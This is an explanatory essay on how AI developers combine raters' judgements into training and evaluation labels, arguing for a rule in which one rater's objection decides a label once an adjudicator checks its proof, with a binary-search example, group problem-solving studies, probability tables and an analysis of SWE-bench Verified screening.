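# Requiring raters to prove the errors they flag, so that one correct objection can decide the label

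## Why one rater's objection needs proof before it can decide a label

Companies that develop AI models pay people, called raters, to judge what the models produce. Raters often disagree about the same output, and somebody then has to combine their judgements into one label, such as "correct", "contains an error" or "response A is better than response B". The usual method is a vote. An alternative lets a single objection decide the label, provided that the rater proves the error (with a failing test, a counterexample or a cited source) and someone else checks and accepts the proof.

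### Where labels come from and where they go

Developers use labels both to train models and to evaluate them. The best-known training method that depends on labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect people's preferences between responses and use them to train a reward model, which predicts how people would judge a response. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher with the reward model. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's account of its own model, raters write a prompt and then choose between two responses according to given criteria. The reward model learns the patterns in those choices, so developers can use its scores in place of raters' judgments.

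Raters often record how much better one response is than another. Lambert describes scales of five or eight steps that run from "A is much better" to "B is much better", though developers commonly reduce the answer to a binary signal before they train a reward model on it. People use much the same interface to compare the responses of two models in an evaluation. A wrong label harms both training and evaluation. If raters label faulty code "correct", the reward model learns to favour similar code, and the model that wrote it gets credit in an evaluation.

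Majority vote is the standard way to combine several raters' judgments of the same output, as *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) notes. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026), which pooled labels from eleven language models rather than people, chose it because it is easy to understand, weights every annotator equally and needs no training data. It had also beaten more elaborate statistical methods in earlier studies, at least with ten to twenty annotators of fairly high quality.

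Majority voting assumes that raters make occasional, independent mistakes, so the others will usually outvote whoever is wrong. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* that combining answers recovers the true signal when disagreement is mainly random error. They add that developers train reward models to predict the majority label, and filter out or give less weight to the items on which raters disagree most. A lone rater's objection is therefore either outvoted or attached to an item that is dropped or given less weight.

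A majority of raters can be wrong about a plain matter of fact, but critics of majority voting have mostly focused on matters of opinion. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data annotation, objects that practitioners treat disagreement as noise and so silence minority views, especially on questions with no universal truth, such as whether a remark is toxic.

### Five ratings of a binary search

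Suppose a user asks a model for a function that returns the index of the first occurrence of x in a sorted list, or -1 if x is absent. The model responds with an ordinary binary search, which looks at the middle element, discards the half of the list that cannot contain x, and repeats.

```
def find(a, x):
    low, high = 0, len(a) - 1
    while low <= high:
        mid = (low + high) // 2
        if a[mid] < x:
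            low = mid + 1
        elif a[mid] > x:
            high = mid - 1
        else:
            return mid
    return -1
```

Five raters judge whether the code is correct. Four of them try lists such as [1,3,5,7], look up some numbers that are in the list and some that are not, get the right answer every time, and approve. The fifth submits the list [1,2,2,2,3] with x = 2. The code should return 1, the index of the first 2 counting from 0. Instead, it starts with low = 0 and high = 4, looks at index 2, finds a 2 there and returns 2.

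The four who approved were not obviously careless. No list without repeats could have shown them the error, because every occurrence in such a list is the first. Even a list with repeats can fail to reveal it. On [1,2,2], for example, the code happens to return index 1, which is correct. The code also correctly solves the similar task of finding any occurrence of x. The documentation of Java's own binary search gives "no guarantee which one will be found" when elements repeat, as quoted in OpenJDK's *javadoc for java.util.Arrays.binarySearch(Object[],Object) is unclear*, an entry in the open-source Java project's bug tracker. Bertrand Meyer's *Getting a Program Right (7)*, part of a series of articles on writing a binary search, also counts any index at which x appears as correct. The response would pass by those standards and fails only because the user wrote "first".

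The four approvals come from the same kind of test with the same blind spot, so they are not four independent pieces of evidence, and more approvals of that kind would add nothing. The condition that Ghafouri and colleagues state for aggregation therefore does not hold.

What label the response gets depends on the rule for combining the ratings.

Under the *majority rule*, the label is whatever most raters chose. Four beat one, and the response goes into the training data as "correct".

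A flag is a rater's claim that an output contains a particular error. Under the *any-flag rule*, one flag is enough to label the output "contains an error", and nobody checks the claim.

Under the *verified-flag rule*, one flag is also enough, but only if an adjudicator accepts its demonstration. The demonstration is the evidence the rater submits with the flag so that someone else can check it. Here, it consists of the list, the value of x, the answer the task requires and the answer the code gives. The adjudicator is the person, panel or program that accepts or rejects the demonstration. Running the code on [1,2,2,2,3] takes a moment and returns 2, but the task requires 1, so the label is "contains an error".

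On this example, the any-flag rule works as well as the verified-flag rule and requires no checking. Their results differ when the fifth rater is wrong. Suppose a repaired response keeps searching to the left after it finds a match, so it returns the first occurrence. Four raters approve it. The fifth flags it for crashing on an empty list, without having tried one. But the loop never starts on an empty list, and the code correctly returns -1.

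| Rule | Ordinary search, flagged with [1,2,2,2,3] | Repaired search, flagged for a crash that does not happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority | "correct" (wrong label) | "correct" (right label) |
| Any-flag | "contains an error" (right label) | "contains an error" (wrong label) |
| Verified-flag | "contains an error" (right label) | "correct" (right label) |

The last row assumes an adjudicator who makes no mistakes, which is a large assumption.

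### Telling a good objection from a bad one

The vote is four to one in both columns of the table, so any rule that only counts votes must treat the two cases the same way. It either overrules the one rater who was right or also lets a careless or dishonest rater decide the label.

Lone dissent can be common. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a test of AI tools that review code, three human experts and one AI model sorted 60 review comments into real bugs, valid suggestions and noise. Exactly one of the four disagreed with the rest on 63% of the comments, so a rule for handling a lone dissenter would have applied to most of them. This figure doesn't show how often the dissenter was right, and it doesn't measure human dissent alone because one of the four was a model.

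Raters both miss real errors and flag correct work. *EduPanel* (2026) had experts review an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and raised a false alarm on 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026), single annotators caught only about a fifth of the errors in medical chatbot answers that adjudicators later confirmed. At these rates, often no more than one rater will notice a subtle error, so a majority vote will miss it. False alarms are less frequent, but they add up when one objection is enough to decide the label. If five experts like those in *EduPanel* erred independently, at least one of them would object to about 41% of the correct ratings.

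One also can't judge an objection by how competent it looks. Java's binary search has drawn both correct and mistaken bug reports. OpenJDK's *Arrays.binarySearch does not work for arrays larger than 1<<30* points to the line that computes the middle position and correctly explains that, on a very large array, the sum of the two indices overflows and turns negative. Another OpenJDK report concerns a search for a value larger than everything in the range searched. The reporter lists the array, the exact call and the expected result, and complains that the documentation promises `-(insertion point) - 1` while the code returns `-(low + 1)`. But when the search ends, `low` is the insertion point. In the reporter's example it is 12, and both formulas give -13. The mistaken report looks, if anything, more thorough than the correct one, but somebody can find the mistake by working through the example.

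The verified-flag rule adds this kind of check. A lone rater can still overturn the majority, but only by giving evidence that another person can test. If the claim fails the test, the label does not change.

### One failing case is enough

Only the fifth rater is asked for proof, because a single list that the code handles incorrectly is enough to prove the code wrong. The other four would have to test it on every possible list to prove it right.

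In his series for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, Meyer presents five faulty versions of binary search, and a single case is enough to prove each one wrong. Customers may prefer a guarantee that a program works, but Meyer writes that a counterexample "is a proof all right". The sixth version is correct, but proving that takes a general argument, because no single case can establish it.

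The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's maxim that testing shows the presence of bugs and never their absence is slightly overstated. The newsletter article *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* gives two exceptions: a function with finitely many possible inputs can be tested on all of them, and even when that isn't possible, tests show whether the function works on the inputs tested. For the binary search, there are 56 sorted lists of at most five elements drawn from the numbers 1, 2 and 3. Searching each list for each of the three numbers makes 168 tests, which a computer finishes at once. A rater who ran them all would have found the error in the response. On the repaired response, the same rater would find no errors, but would know only that it works on those 56 lists, not that it works on a list of a thousand elements.

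General arguments have gaps too. *Extra, Extra* (Joshua Bloch, 2006) describes an overflow bug in Java's binary search, which Bloch had written. The same bug was in a version that the programmer Jon Bentley had published in a well-known book after proving it correct and testing it. The bug appears only on arrays of roughly a billion elements or more, and in Java it went unnoticed for about nine years, until it broke someone's program and was reported. The function's users had in effect been a huge majority voting "correct" all that time, and one report rightly outweighed them. Bloch says only that he strongly suspects the repaired code is free of bugs, since to be certain one would have to test every possible input, which is "seldom feasible".

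According to Lambert, a core intuition of preference collection is that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. That seems right for most answers. With an error like this one, though, judging becomes far easier than writing only after somebody has come up with the right list, which everyone else can then get from the demonstration.

The label "contains an error" is therefore stronger than the label "correct". It rests on an instance that anyone can rerun, while "correct" means that no one has proved an error so far.

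### From flag to label

Cecil and Freedman treat labelling factual errors as discovery followed by adjudication. The verified-flag rule divides the work the same way, and the full procedure has six steps.

1. The rater files a flag that names a particular error: "returns a later occurrence when x repeats". "The code looks wrong" will not do, since nobody could check it.

2. The rater attaches the demonstration. For the binary search it consists of the list [1,2,2,2,3], x = 2, the required answer 1 and the returned answer 2. For a factual claim in prose it might be a source that contradicts the claim.

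3. The adjudicator checks it, and has two things to establish: that the code really returns 2, and that the task really requires 1. A computer can settle the first. The second takes a reading of the task, because under the specification of Java's own search the same list would prove nothing.

4. The rater receives a payment or a penalty according to the outcome. Every flag costs an adjudicator time, including the false flags, those on something that is not an error, which honest raters also file. Without some cost to the rater, frivolous flags would pay: flags that a rater has little reason to believe and files for the money or to look diligent.

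5. Someone judges the severity of a proven error, that is, how much it matters to the person who would use the output. If the user's list holds customer numbers that never repeat, the bug in the binary search will never show. If it holds the dates of a patient's visits and the user wants the first entry for a given day, it may show constantly.

6. The label follows. For a label on a single output this is immediate, since an accepted demonstration makes it "contains an error" whatever the other four raters thought. A comparison between two responses takes more. As Lambert points out, the response that raters choose is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the alternative they saw, and both may be wrong. If the rival to the binary search is a function that returns -1 for every list, a proven error in the binary search does not make the rival the better response.

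## When one correct person can persuade a group

For the verified-flag rule to work, a person who has found an error must be able to convince someone who missed it. Psychologists have studied this in discussion groups for decades. They use the phrase "truth wins" to mean that a group adopts the correct answer whenever at least one member has it. On some problems truth nearly always wins, and on others the majority or the most confident member prevails. The experiments mostly used puzzles and short logic or arithmetic problems. None had people judge AI outputs, so they apply to rating only by analogy.

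### From river crossings to "truth wins"

In 1932 the psychologist Marjorie Shaw gave students three puzzles. In one, three jealous husbands and their wives must cross a river in a boat that holds three people. Only the husbands can row, and no wife may be with another man unless her husband is present. Another was the similar missionaries and cannibals puzzle. The last was the Tower of Hanoi, where the solver moves a stack of discs one at a time without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Twenty-one students worked alone, and five groups of four worked together. The groups did much better, and Shaw credited the interaction between their members.

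Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, looked for a simpler explanation: four people are more likely than one to include somebody who can solve the puzzle. If a person working alone succeeds with probability p, all k members of a group fail with probability (1 − p)^k. A group that adopts any member's solution therefore succeeds with probability

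1 − (1 − p)^k

| Puzzle | Solved by individuals | Solved by groups of four | Predicted for groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jealous husbands | 3 of 21 | 3 of 5 | 46% |
| Missionaries and cannibals | 0 of 21 | 3 of 5 | 0% |
| Tower of Hanoi | 2 of 21 | 2 of 5 | 33% |

With only five groups, chance could easily explain the gaps between prediction and result on the husbands puzzle and the Tower of Hanoi. The gap on the missionaries puzzle is harder to attribute to chance, because three groups solved it and no individual did.

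Lorge and Solomon therefore tried a second model, in which a puzzle has two stages that different members of a group can solve. In the husbands puzzle, the first stage is realising that the boat should carry just one couple, although it has room for three people. Suppose that 15% of people can solve the whole puzzle, 15% only the first stage and 15% only the second. Then 61% of groups of four should succeed, and 60% did. But Lorge and Solomon picked those percentages to match the result, so the fit shows only that members solving different stages could explain the result.

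Both 1955 models assume that "truth wins", meaning that a group member who solves the problem will persuade the others. Lorge and Solomon did not expect a majority who couldn't solve the puzzle to stop an able minority in Shaw's groups, and they chose their statistical test on that basis. Later researchers, including Davis in *Models for the Classification of Problems and the Prediction of Group Problem-Solving* (1961), kept trying to use the results of people working alone to predict how groups would do.

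According to *Group Problem Solving*, a set of University of Oregon course notes, groups working on problems with correct answers generally seem to follow a rule called "truth-supported wins". Under this rule, a group accepts the correct answer if at least two members find it. The exception is eureka problems, which people solve by sudden insight and which need only one member to find the answer. The notes suggest that groups tend to treat a problem that any one member could solve as if it needed everyone's contribution.

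Needing an ally matters most when few people can solve the problem. If one person in five can solve it, 59% of randomly formed groups of four contain at least one solver, but only 18% contain two or more.

### Four conditions for a demonstrable answer

In 1986 the psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Ellis set out when one member should be able to convince the rest. They were concerned with "intellective" tasks, which have an answer that someone can show to be correct within a verbal or mathematical system. At the other end of the spectrum are tasks of judgement, such as deciding which of two essays reads better. Laughlin and Ellis gave four conditions for a demonstrable answer:

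1. The members share a system of concepts, such as arithmetic or logic.

2. They have enough information. A single equation with two unknowns has no unique solution, and no amount of argument will produce one.

3. The members who cannot solve the problem themselves know enough to recognise and accept a correct solution when someone proposes it.

4. The member with the correct answer has the ability, the motivation and the time to demonstrate it to the others.

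The Wason selection task, a logic puzzle, meets these conditions for most adults, though few solve it alone. In one version, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7. Many people choose the 4 instead of the 7, but nothing behind the 4 could break the rule, while a vowel behind the 7 would. Someone who sees this needs only to ask the others what would follow if there were an A behind the 7.

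Moshman and Geil (1998) compared people who discussed the task in small groups with people who worked alone. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, report that 70% to 80% of participants solved it in groups, compared with 10% to 20% when the same people, or people from the same population, worked alone.

Rejecting a wrong answer can be easier than recognising a correct one. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) compared four-person groups with sets of four people working independently to infer a general rule from evidence. The groups did only as well as the second-best individual at finding correct hypotheses, roughly as one would expect under "truth-supported wins", but they matched the best individual at rejecting implausible ones. This makes sense if one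 conflicting example can disprove a proposed rule, while several different rules may fit all the evidence so far. A rater who flags an error is also asking people to reject something, which should be the easier task.

In a second experiment, the groups had more time and more evidence, and they matched the best individual on both counts. This is consistent with the fourth condition, which concerns time, but the extra evidence may also have helped.

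### Arguments or confidence

A group that reaches the right answer may have been persuaded by a good argument, or it may have just followed its most confident member, who happened to be right. Trouche and colleagues tried to separate these two explanations.

In the first experiment, 42 students in Paris solved problems that people tend to get wrong in the same way. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, how much does the ball cost? The answer is 5 cents, though most people think of 10. Each student then read a printed argument from an earlier participant and could change their answer. Students changed their minds in 18 of 40 cases when they had been wrong and read an argument for the correct answer, but in none of 35 cases when they had been right and read an argument for the wrong one. The arguments contained no phrases such as "it's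 obvious" and came from people with no special authority.

The next experiment, run online, used a logic problem. Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda. Linda is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people answer that they can't tell without knowing whether Linda is married. After reading one written argument, 65 of the 166 people who had given this wrong answer (39%) changed their minds. The more confident half were no less likely to do so (42%) than the less confident half (36%).

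The argument's wording, rather than its logic, might have persuaded people. To check, Trouche and colleagues altered the question so that the same argument no longer worked and "cannot be determined" became correct. Only one of the 26 people who had answered correctly then accepted the argument. This is the closest the experiments come to testing an invalid demonstration. The result is encouraging, but those 26 people already had the right answer, and an adjudicator who has not worked it out may be easier to fool.

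Trouche and colleagues then gave the Linda problem to students in Switzerland, first alone and then in groups of three to five. The share who answered correctly rose from 22% to 63%. In all 11 groups where at least one member had been right, the group adopted the correct answer. In five of them, a single member convinced others who had all agreed on the same wrong answer. In four of the 11, the most confident member had been wrong. Three more groups found the answer although every member had started out wrong, so discussion sometimes does more than spread one person's solution.

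The perfect score depends partly on whom Trouche and colleagues counted. They treated people as correct only if they also gave a sound justification, which removed lucky guessers. They also excluded a group that rejected the answer despite having a correct member. That group argued that "married" and "not married" don't cover everyone, since widowers and people in civil unions might fit neither. Its members understood the logic but did not accept the concepts, so the group did not meet Laughlin and Ellis's first condition.

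People are much more likely to correct a wrong answer when they hear why someone disagrees than when they only see that someone does. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, divided 226 students into 12 groups of about 19 and gave them the bat-and-ball and Linda problems. In half the groups, students could talk to their neighbours. In the other half, they could only look at their neighbours' answers. Correct answers spread quickly through the groups that talked, even when only two people out of 14 or three out of 24 had them at first. Looking at neighbours' answers led to no faster improvement than working alone.

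*Correct Me if I'm Wrong* used a task slightly closer to a practical question, in which participants had to work out how to stabilise the climate. Success rates were 38% for individuals, 65% for pairs and 75% for larger groups, but only the difference between individuals and larger groups was statistically significant. This task too had a known correct answer.

### Correct members who fail to persuade

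A group with a correct member doesn't always adopt the correct answer, even when that answer is simple. Trouche and colleagues also tested French ten-year-olds on three arithmetic problems. On two of them, 14 of the 15 groups with a correct member adopted the correct answer. On the other, only eight of 13 did. In that problem, a collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. The profit is €20, but many people say €10, because buying the stamp back for €10 more than it sold for looks like a loss.

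The children who answered correctly had good reasons, but Trouche and colleagues suggest that they had trouble explaining what was wrong with the tempting answer. Johnson and Torcivia (1967) had found a similar problem in pairs of adults. A different example can help. The share of undergraduates who gave the tempting answer fell from 46% to 12% when a version of the problem involved two separate objects. Likewise, a rater who knows the right answer may still need a case that exposes the mistake, as [1,2,2,2,3] does for the binary search.

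A confident member who is wrong can also persuade a group. Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997) gave pairs easy mathematical problems. In 12 pairs the more confident partner was wrong, and seven of those pairs adopted the wrong answer, though in some of them both partners may have been wrong. Aramovich and Larson (2013) found that when only one member had the correct answer, that member sometimes kept it to themselves if they weren't sure of it. Trouche and colleagues respond that on multiple-choice problems some of the unsure members may have guessed, and a person who guessed can't demonstrate that the answer is correct.

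A correct person may not persuade listeners who find the problem too hard. In an experiment by Levin and Druyan (1993), children's answers to a physics problem got worse after they discussed it. The problem depended on the difference between ordinary and angular speed, and the children lacked the concepts they needed to recognise the correct solution.

Groups tend to go with the majority on questions of judgement, where nobody can demonstrate an answer. The same can happen on questions that have a correct answer but leave people relying on memory or perception. Bower's *Two heads sometimes better than one* describes work by the psychologist Asher Koriat in which following the most confident member of a small group often succeeded, because people tended to be more confident when they held the majority opinion. It failed when the majority was wrong. A rater who remembers a fact correctly is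 in a weak position against four who remember it differently, but the fact becomes much easier to demonstrate if the rater can produce a reliable source.

### From a discussion to a written demonstration

Raters usually don't talk to each other. Under the verified-flag rule, a rater who flags an error has to convince an adjudicator with a written demonstration, rather than a group through discussion.

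Here, sharing a system of concepts means that the rater and adjudicator agree on what counts as an error. For the binary search, both must read "first occurrence" in the same way and count list positions from 0. If the rater insists on the first occurrence and the adjudicator would accept any occurrence, more logic won't settle their disagreement, just as it wouldn't settle the students' disagreement about civil unions.

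The adjudicator has enough information when the user's request and any sources the adjudicator can consult determine the right answer. Many complaints about tone or style don't meet this condition, and neither do some real errors.

The requirement that others recognise a correct solution becomes much easier to meet in one way, because only the adjudicator has to accept the demonstration. The four raters who approved the binary search don't have to change their minds. The adjudicator acts as the ally that "truth-supported wins" calls for. In a discussion group, that ally must also have found the answer, which will be rare for a subtle error, but the adjudicator only has to recognise the error when shown the list that makes the search fail. The drawback is that one adjudicator who lacks the necessary knowledge can reject a correct flag, whereas a group offers several people to persuade.

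The last condition is that the rater must have the ability, the time and a reason to turn a suspicion into evidence. A rater who is paid the same for approving the code in a minute as for spending 20 minutes finding a test that it fails has little reason to look for one.

A written argument can be less persuasive than a discussion because a reader who does not follow it cannot ask about it. In the experiments by Trouche and colleagues, a single written argument for the correct answer changed between 39% and 49% of wrong answers, while face-to-face groups with a correct member did far better on the same logic problem. The two figures come from different populations, and the groups had been told to reach a consensus, so the gap does not cleanly measure what discussion adds. An adjudicator is also in a better position than those readers, with no wrong answer to give up and often the means to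 run the code. The argument still needs to be complete. Claidière and colleagues found that complete arguments for the Linda problem persuaded 50% of the people who had given the usual wrong answer, and incomplete ones only 22%. An adjudicator might likewise be unconvinced by "Fails when x repeats", even if it is true, but would have accepted the list, the call and the two results.

The other raters also lose the chance to reply. In a discussion, one of the four could have answered the fifth rater's false claim that the repaired search crashes on an empty list. Mercier, a co-author of both sets of experiments on arguments, argues that more debate and conflict of opinion lead to better outcomes, because people then spend more effort evaluating arguments than producing them. Without a debate, the adjudicator has to criticize the rater's argument alone. Raters who work separately also cannot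 combine their work as Lorge and Solomon's second model allows, where one might notice that repeats look suspicious and another might build the test. A developer could restore some of this exchange by letting the adjudicator send questions back, or by showing the flag to another rater for a reply.

Working apart protects a lone rater from the pressure to conform. The fifth rater files the flag without knowing that four others have approved the code, so they have less reason to stay silent than the unsure members in Aramovich and Larson's groups. If the developer hides the vote count, the adjudicator can also judge the demonstration without knowing how many raters disagreed with it or how confident they were.

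## How majority, any-flag and verified-flag rules compare in numbers

Raters who work separately each get their own chance to notice an error. Lorge and Solomon asked a similar question about how often a group of four includes someone who can solve a puzzle. With a few additions, their formula gives the chance that each rule produces the right label. It assumes that raters err independently, which is only partly true of real raters.

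### The formulas

Suppose n raters judge the same output. If it contains an error, each rater flags the error with probability p, the detection rate. If the output is sound (contains no error), each rater flags it with probability f, the false-flag rate. Under the verified-flag rule, the adjudicator accepts a valid demonstration with probability v and an invalid one with probability u. A perfect adjudicator has v = 1 and u = 0.

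Under the any-flag rule, the chance of catching a flawed output is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is Lorge and Solomon's formula with "flags the error" in place of "solves the puzzle".

Under the verified-flag rule, a rater changes the label only by flagging the error and then convincing the adjudicator. A rater does both with probability pv, so pv replaces p.

Under majority rule with five raters, at least three must flag the error. There are ten ways to pick three raters out of five, five ways to pick four and one way to pick all five, so the chance that at least three flag it is 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵. For any odd n, the chance of a majority is the sum of C(n,k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) over every k greater than n/2, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick k raters out of n.

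For sound outputs, f replaces p and fu replaces pv, because a demonstration of an error that does not exist is always invalid.

| Rule | Chance that a flawed output is labelled "contains an error" | Chance that a sound output is labelled "contains an error" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority | sum of C(n,k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) for k > n/2 | sum of C(n,k) f^k (1 − f)^(n−k) for k > n/2 |
| Any-flag | 1 − (1 − p)^n | 1 − (1 − f)^n |
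| Verified-flag | 1 − (1 − pv)^n | 1 − (1 − fu)^n |

The any-flag rule is the special case of the verified-flag rule in which the adjudicator accepts everything (v = u = 1).

### Five raters and a thousand outputs

Suppose that 20% of the outputs are flawed, and that there are five raters with p = 0.3 and f = 0.1 and an adjudicator with v = 0.9 and u = 0.1. The raters' numbers are realistic, because the detection rate lies between the rates in Cecil and Freedman's work and in *EduPanel*, and the false-flag rate matches *EduPanel*'s. The adjudicator's numbers are guesses.

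| Rule | Flawed outputs caught | Sound outputs wrongly marked | Share of "contains an error" labels that are right | Wrong labels per 1,000 outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority | 16% | 0.9% | 83% | 174 |
| Any-flag | 83% | 41% | 34% | 361 |
| Verified-flag | 79% | 4.9% | 80% | 81 |

A majority of raters rarely flags an error, but it is usually right when it does. Under majority rule, 167 of the 200 flawed outputs in a thousand go into the training data as "correct".

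The any-flag rule catches 166 of the 200 flawed outputs but also wrongly flags 328 of the 800 sound ones, making 362 mistakes in total. Labelling every output "correct" without using raters would make 200 mistakes, so on these numbers the any-flag rule is worse than having no raters.

Adding the adjudicator misses eight errors that the any-flag rule would have caught, but avoids mislabeling 288 sound outputs. Most of the benefit comes from u being small. If the adjudicator accepted valid demonstrations only half the time, the verified-flag rule would still catch 56% of flawed outputs, more than three times as many as the majority rule.

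Requiring two flags out of five could be a simple compromise between the majority and any-flag rules, and it resembles the "truth-supported wins" rule that discussion groups often follow. It would catch 47% of flawed outputs and wrongly mark 8.1% of sound ones as flawed. The verified-flag rule catches more flawed outputs and wrongly marks fewer sound ones.

These figures do not count false flags on flawed outputs, as when a rater flags the faulty binary search for crashing on an empty list. Under the any-flag rule, such a flag produces the right label. Counting these cases raises the any-flag catch rate from 83% to 90%, although nobody has found the actual error in the added cases. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, cite a test of automated tools that look for defects in benchmark tasks, in which counting every flagged task as a detection overstated the share of defects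 found by up to 54 percentage points.

### SWE-bench Verified, where one flag in three was enough

In 2024, OpenAI applied an any-flag rule on a large scale to clean up SWE-bench, a benchmark that gives an AI system a bug report from an open-source Python project and runs hidden tests on the fix. The screeners judged the benchmark's tasks, not AI outputs, but the problem of combining their judgements was the same.

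Some of the tasks were unfair. In one, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn reported that a function ignored its `copy` setting. The hidden test required the function to warn, with specific wording, that the setting would be removed. The report did not mention this warning, so anyone who only made the setting work would fail.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers screened 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. The developers first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had carefully labelled. Three developers then judged whether each task's description was too vague and whether its tests might reject valid solutions. They answered each question on a scale from 0 to 3, where a 2 or 3 meant the task should be removed.

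OpenAI kept the most severe of the three answers, reasoning that people easily miss problems and that the problems can be ambiguous. It also dropped tasks for which anyone reported another major issue. One objection out of three was therefore enough to remove a task. *SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025) mentions a moderator who resolved disagreements, but OpenAI's own account does not.

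The rule removed 68.3% of the tasks. At least one developer flagged the description in 38.3% of tasks and the tests in 61.1%. OpenAI accepted that this would remove more good tasks than a less strict rule, and called the filtering "likely to be overzealous", but did not estimate how many good tasks were removed.

OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* required developers to explain each of their two answers in at least 100 characters and, for the description, to refer to specific files, functions or lines of code where relevant. This comes close to requiring a demonstration, but the instructions don't provide for anybody to check the explanations, and a flag removed a task however poor its explanation was. A check would have been easy in the scikit-learn case, because it only requires reading the bug report next to the test.

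A two-of-three rule would have removed far fewer tasks. Two later analyses of the annotations OpenAI published allow an estimate. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), which develops an automated way of judging such tasks, used only the tasks on which all three developers agreed. By its counts, all three flagged the tests of 321 tasks and cleared those of 660, which leaves 718 on which they split. On the clarity of the description, all three flagged 61 tasks, and they split on 589.

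The number of splits with two flags rather than one is still unknown, but it can be estimated from the developers' agreement, which Oliva and colleagues measured with Krippendorff's alpha. This statistic is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the tests it was 0.41. In each of the 718 splits, two of the three pairs of developers disagreed, so 28% of all pairs disagreed. An alpha of 0.41 then implies that about 48% would have disagreed by chance, which is the rate expected if developers flag the tests about 39% of the time. For flags to be that frequent, roughly 330 of the 718 splits must have had two flags.

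Oliva and colleagues give alpha as 0.24 in one place and 0.21 in another. The estimates below allow for this discrepancy and for rounding in the figure for tests. They also assume that Oliva and colleagues divided the answers into severe and not severe before computing alpha, as they did with their own labels.

| Problem | Flagged by at least one of three | By at least two (estimate) | By all three |
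| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tests may reject valid solutions | 61.1% | 35–41% | 19% |
| Description too vague | 38.3% | 11–14% | 4% |

Since some tasks have both problems, a two-of-three rule would have removed between 35% and 55% of the tasks, leaving aside the other major issues. So objections that no second developer shared removed at least an eighth of all the tasks, and perhaps a third. The annotations can't show how many of those objections were right.

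OpenAI could accept false flags because it needed only 500 tasks and had far more. Losing a good task did little harm, while keeping a bad one would have made AI systems look less capable than they were. In the example with five raters, 17% of the outputs that a majority passes are flawed, compared with 6.6% under the any-flag rule and 5.2% under the verified-flag rule. The verified-flag rule also passes 80% of all outputs, while the any-flag rule passes only about half. False flags do more harm when a developer trains a reward model on the labels, because sound outputs that raters wrongly flag go into the training data as examples of what to avoid.

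Other projects have required agreement instead. For *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), which extends the benchmark to other programming languages, two annotators labelled each task separately, then reviewed each other's work until they agreed on a label. Requiring agreement without this review can miss most problems. In *SWE-rebench V2*, Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) had three language models look for vague descriptions and used OpenAI's any-of-three labels as the right answers. When they averaged the models' scores, they found 31% of the vague descriptions, and 73% of their flags were right. Requiring consensus raised the share of correct flags to 88% but reduced the share of vague descriptions found to 6%. Some of OpenAI's flags were presumably false, so its labels are an imperfect standard.

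### Errors that every rater misses

Many bad tests seem to have passed review by three of OpenAI's developers. If the developers had erred independently, few problems should have got through. Three developers who each spotted a given problem half the time would all miss it only one time in eight.

In *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, two of the researchers rechecked the annotations and discarded 148 (22%) of the 660 tasks whose tests all three developers had cleared. They discarded these tasks because the tests required an exact error message that the description never gave, or because they could not agree about the task. The developers had specific instructions to look out for unstated error messages. Some may have noticed them and judged them acceptable by a different standard, but the effect on the label is the same.

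Aggarwal and Hu reached a similar figure for the final 500 tasks using a different method. They had two language models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, judge whether a competent developer could write a correct fix that the tests would reject. Both models flagged 117 tasks (23%). The pair wrongly flagged only 4% of tasks known to be fine, though these were clear cases and the models may do worse on borderline ones. OpenAI also found flawed tasks among the 500 when it audited the benchmark in 2026.

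Shared blind spots hurt the single-flag rules more than they hurt majority rule. Suppose that half of all flawed outputs contain an error that no rater ever notices, and that each rater catches 60% of the errors in the other half. The average detection rate is still 30%, but the results change considerably.

| Rule | Caught if every error is equally hard | Caught if half are invisible to all raters |
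| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority | 16% | 34% |
| Any-flag | 83% | 49% |
| Verified-flag | 79% | 49% |

The single-flag rules now catch fewer errors because extra raters don't help with the invisible errors and are mostly unnecessary for the rest. The majority rule catches more because the visible errors are now easy enough for three raters to notice. The verified-flag rule still catches more errors than the majority rule, but it also wrongly marks more sound outputs. It therefore no longer produces fewer wrong labels, with 141 per thousand outputs compared with 139 for the majority rule.

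Extra raters help more if they test in different ways. For the binary search, one rater who tries lists with repeated values helps more than fifty who don't.

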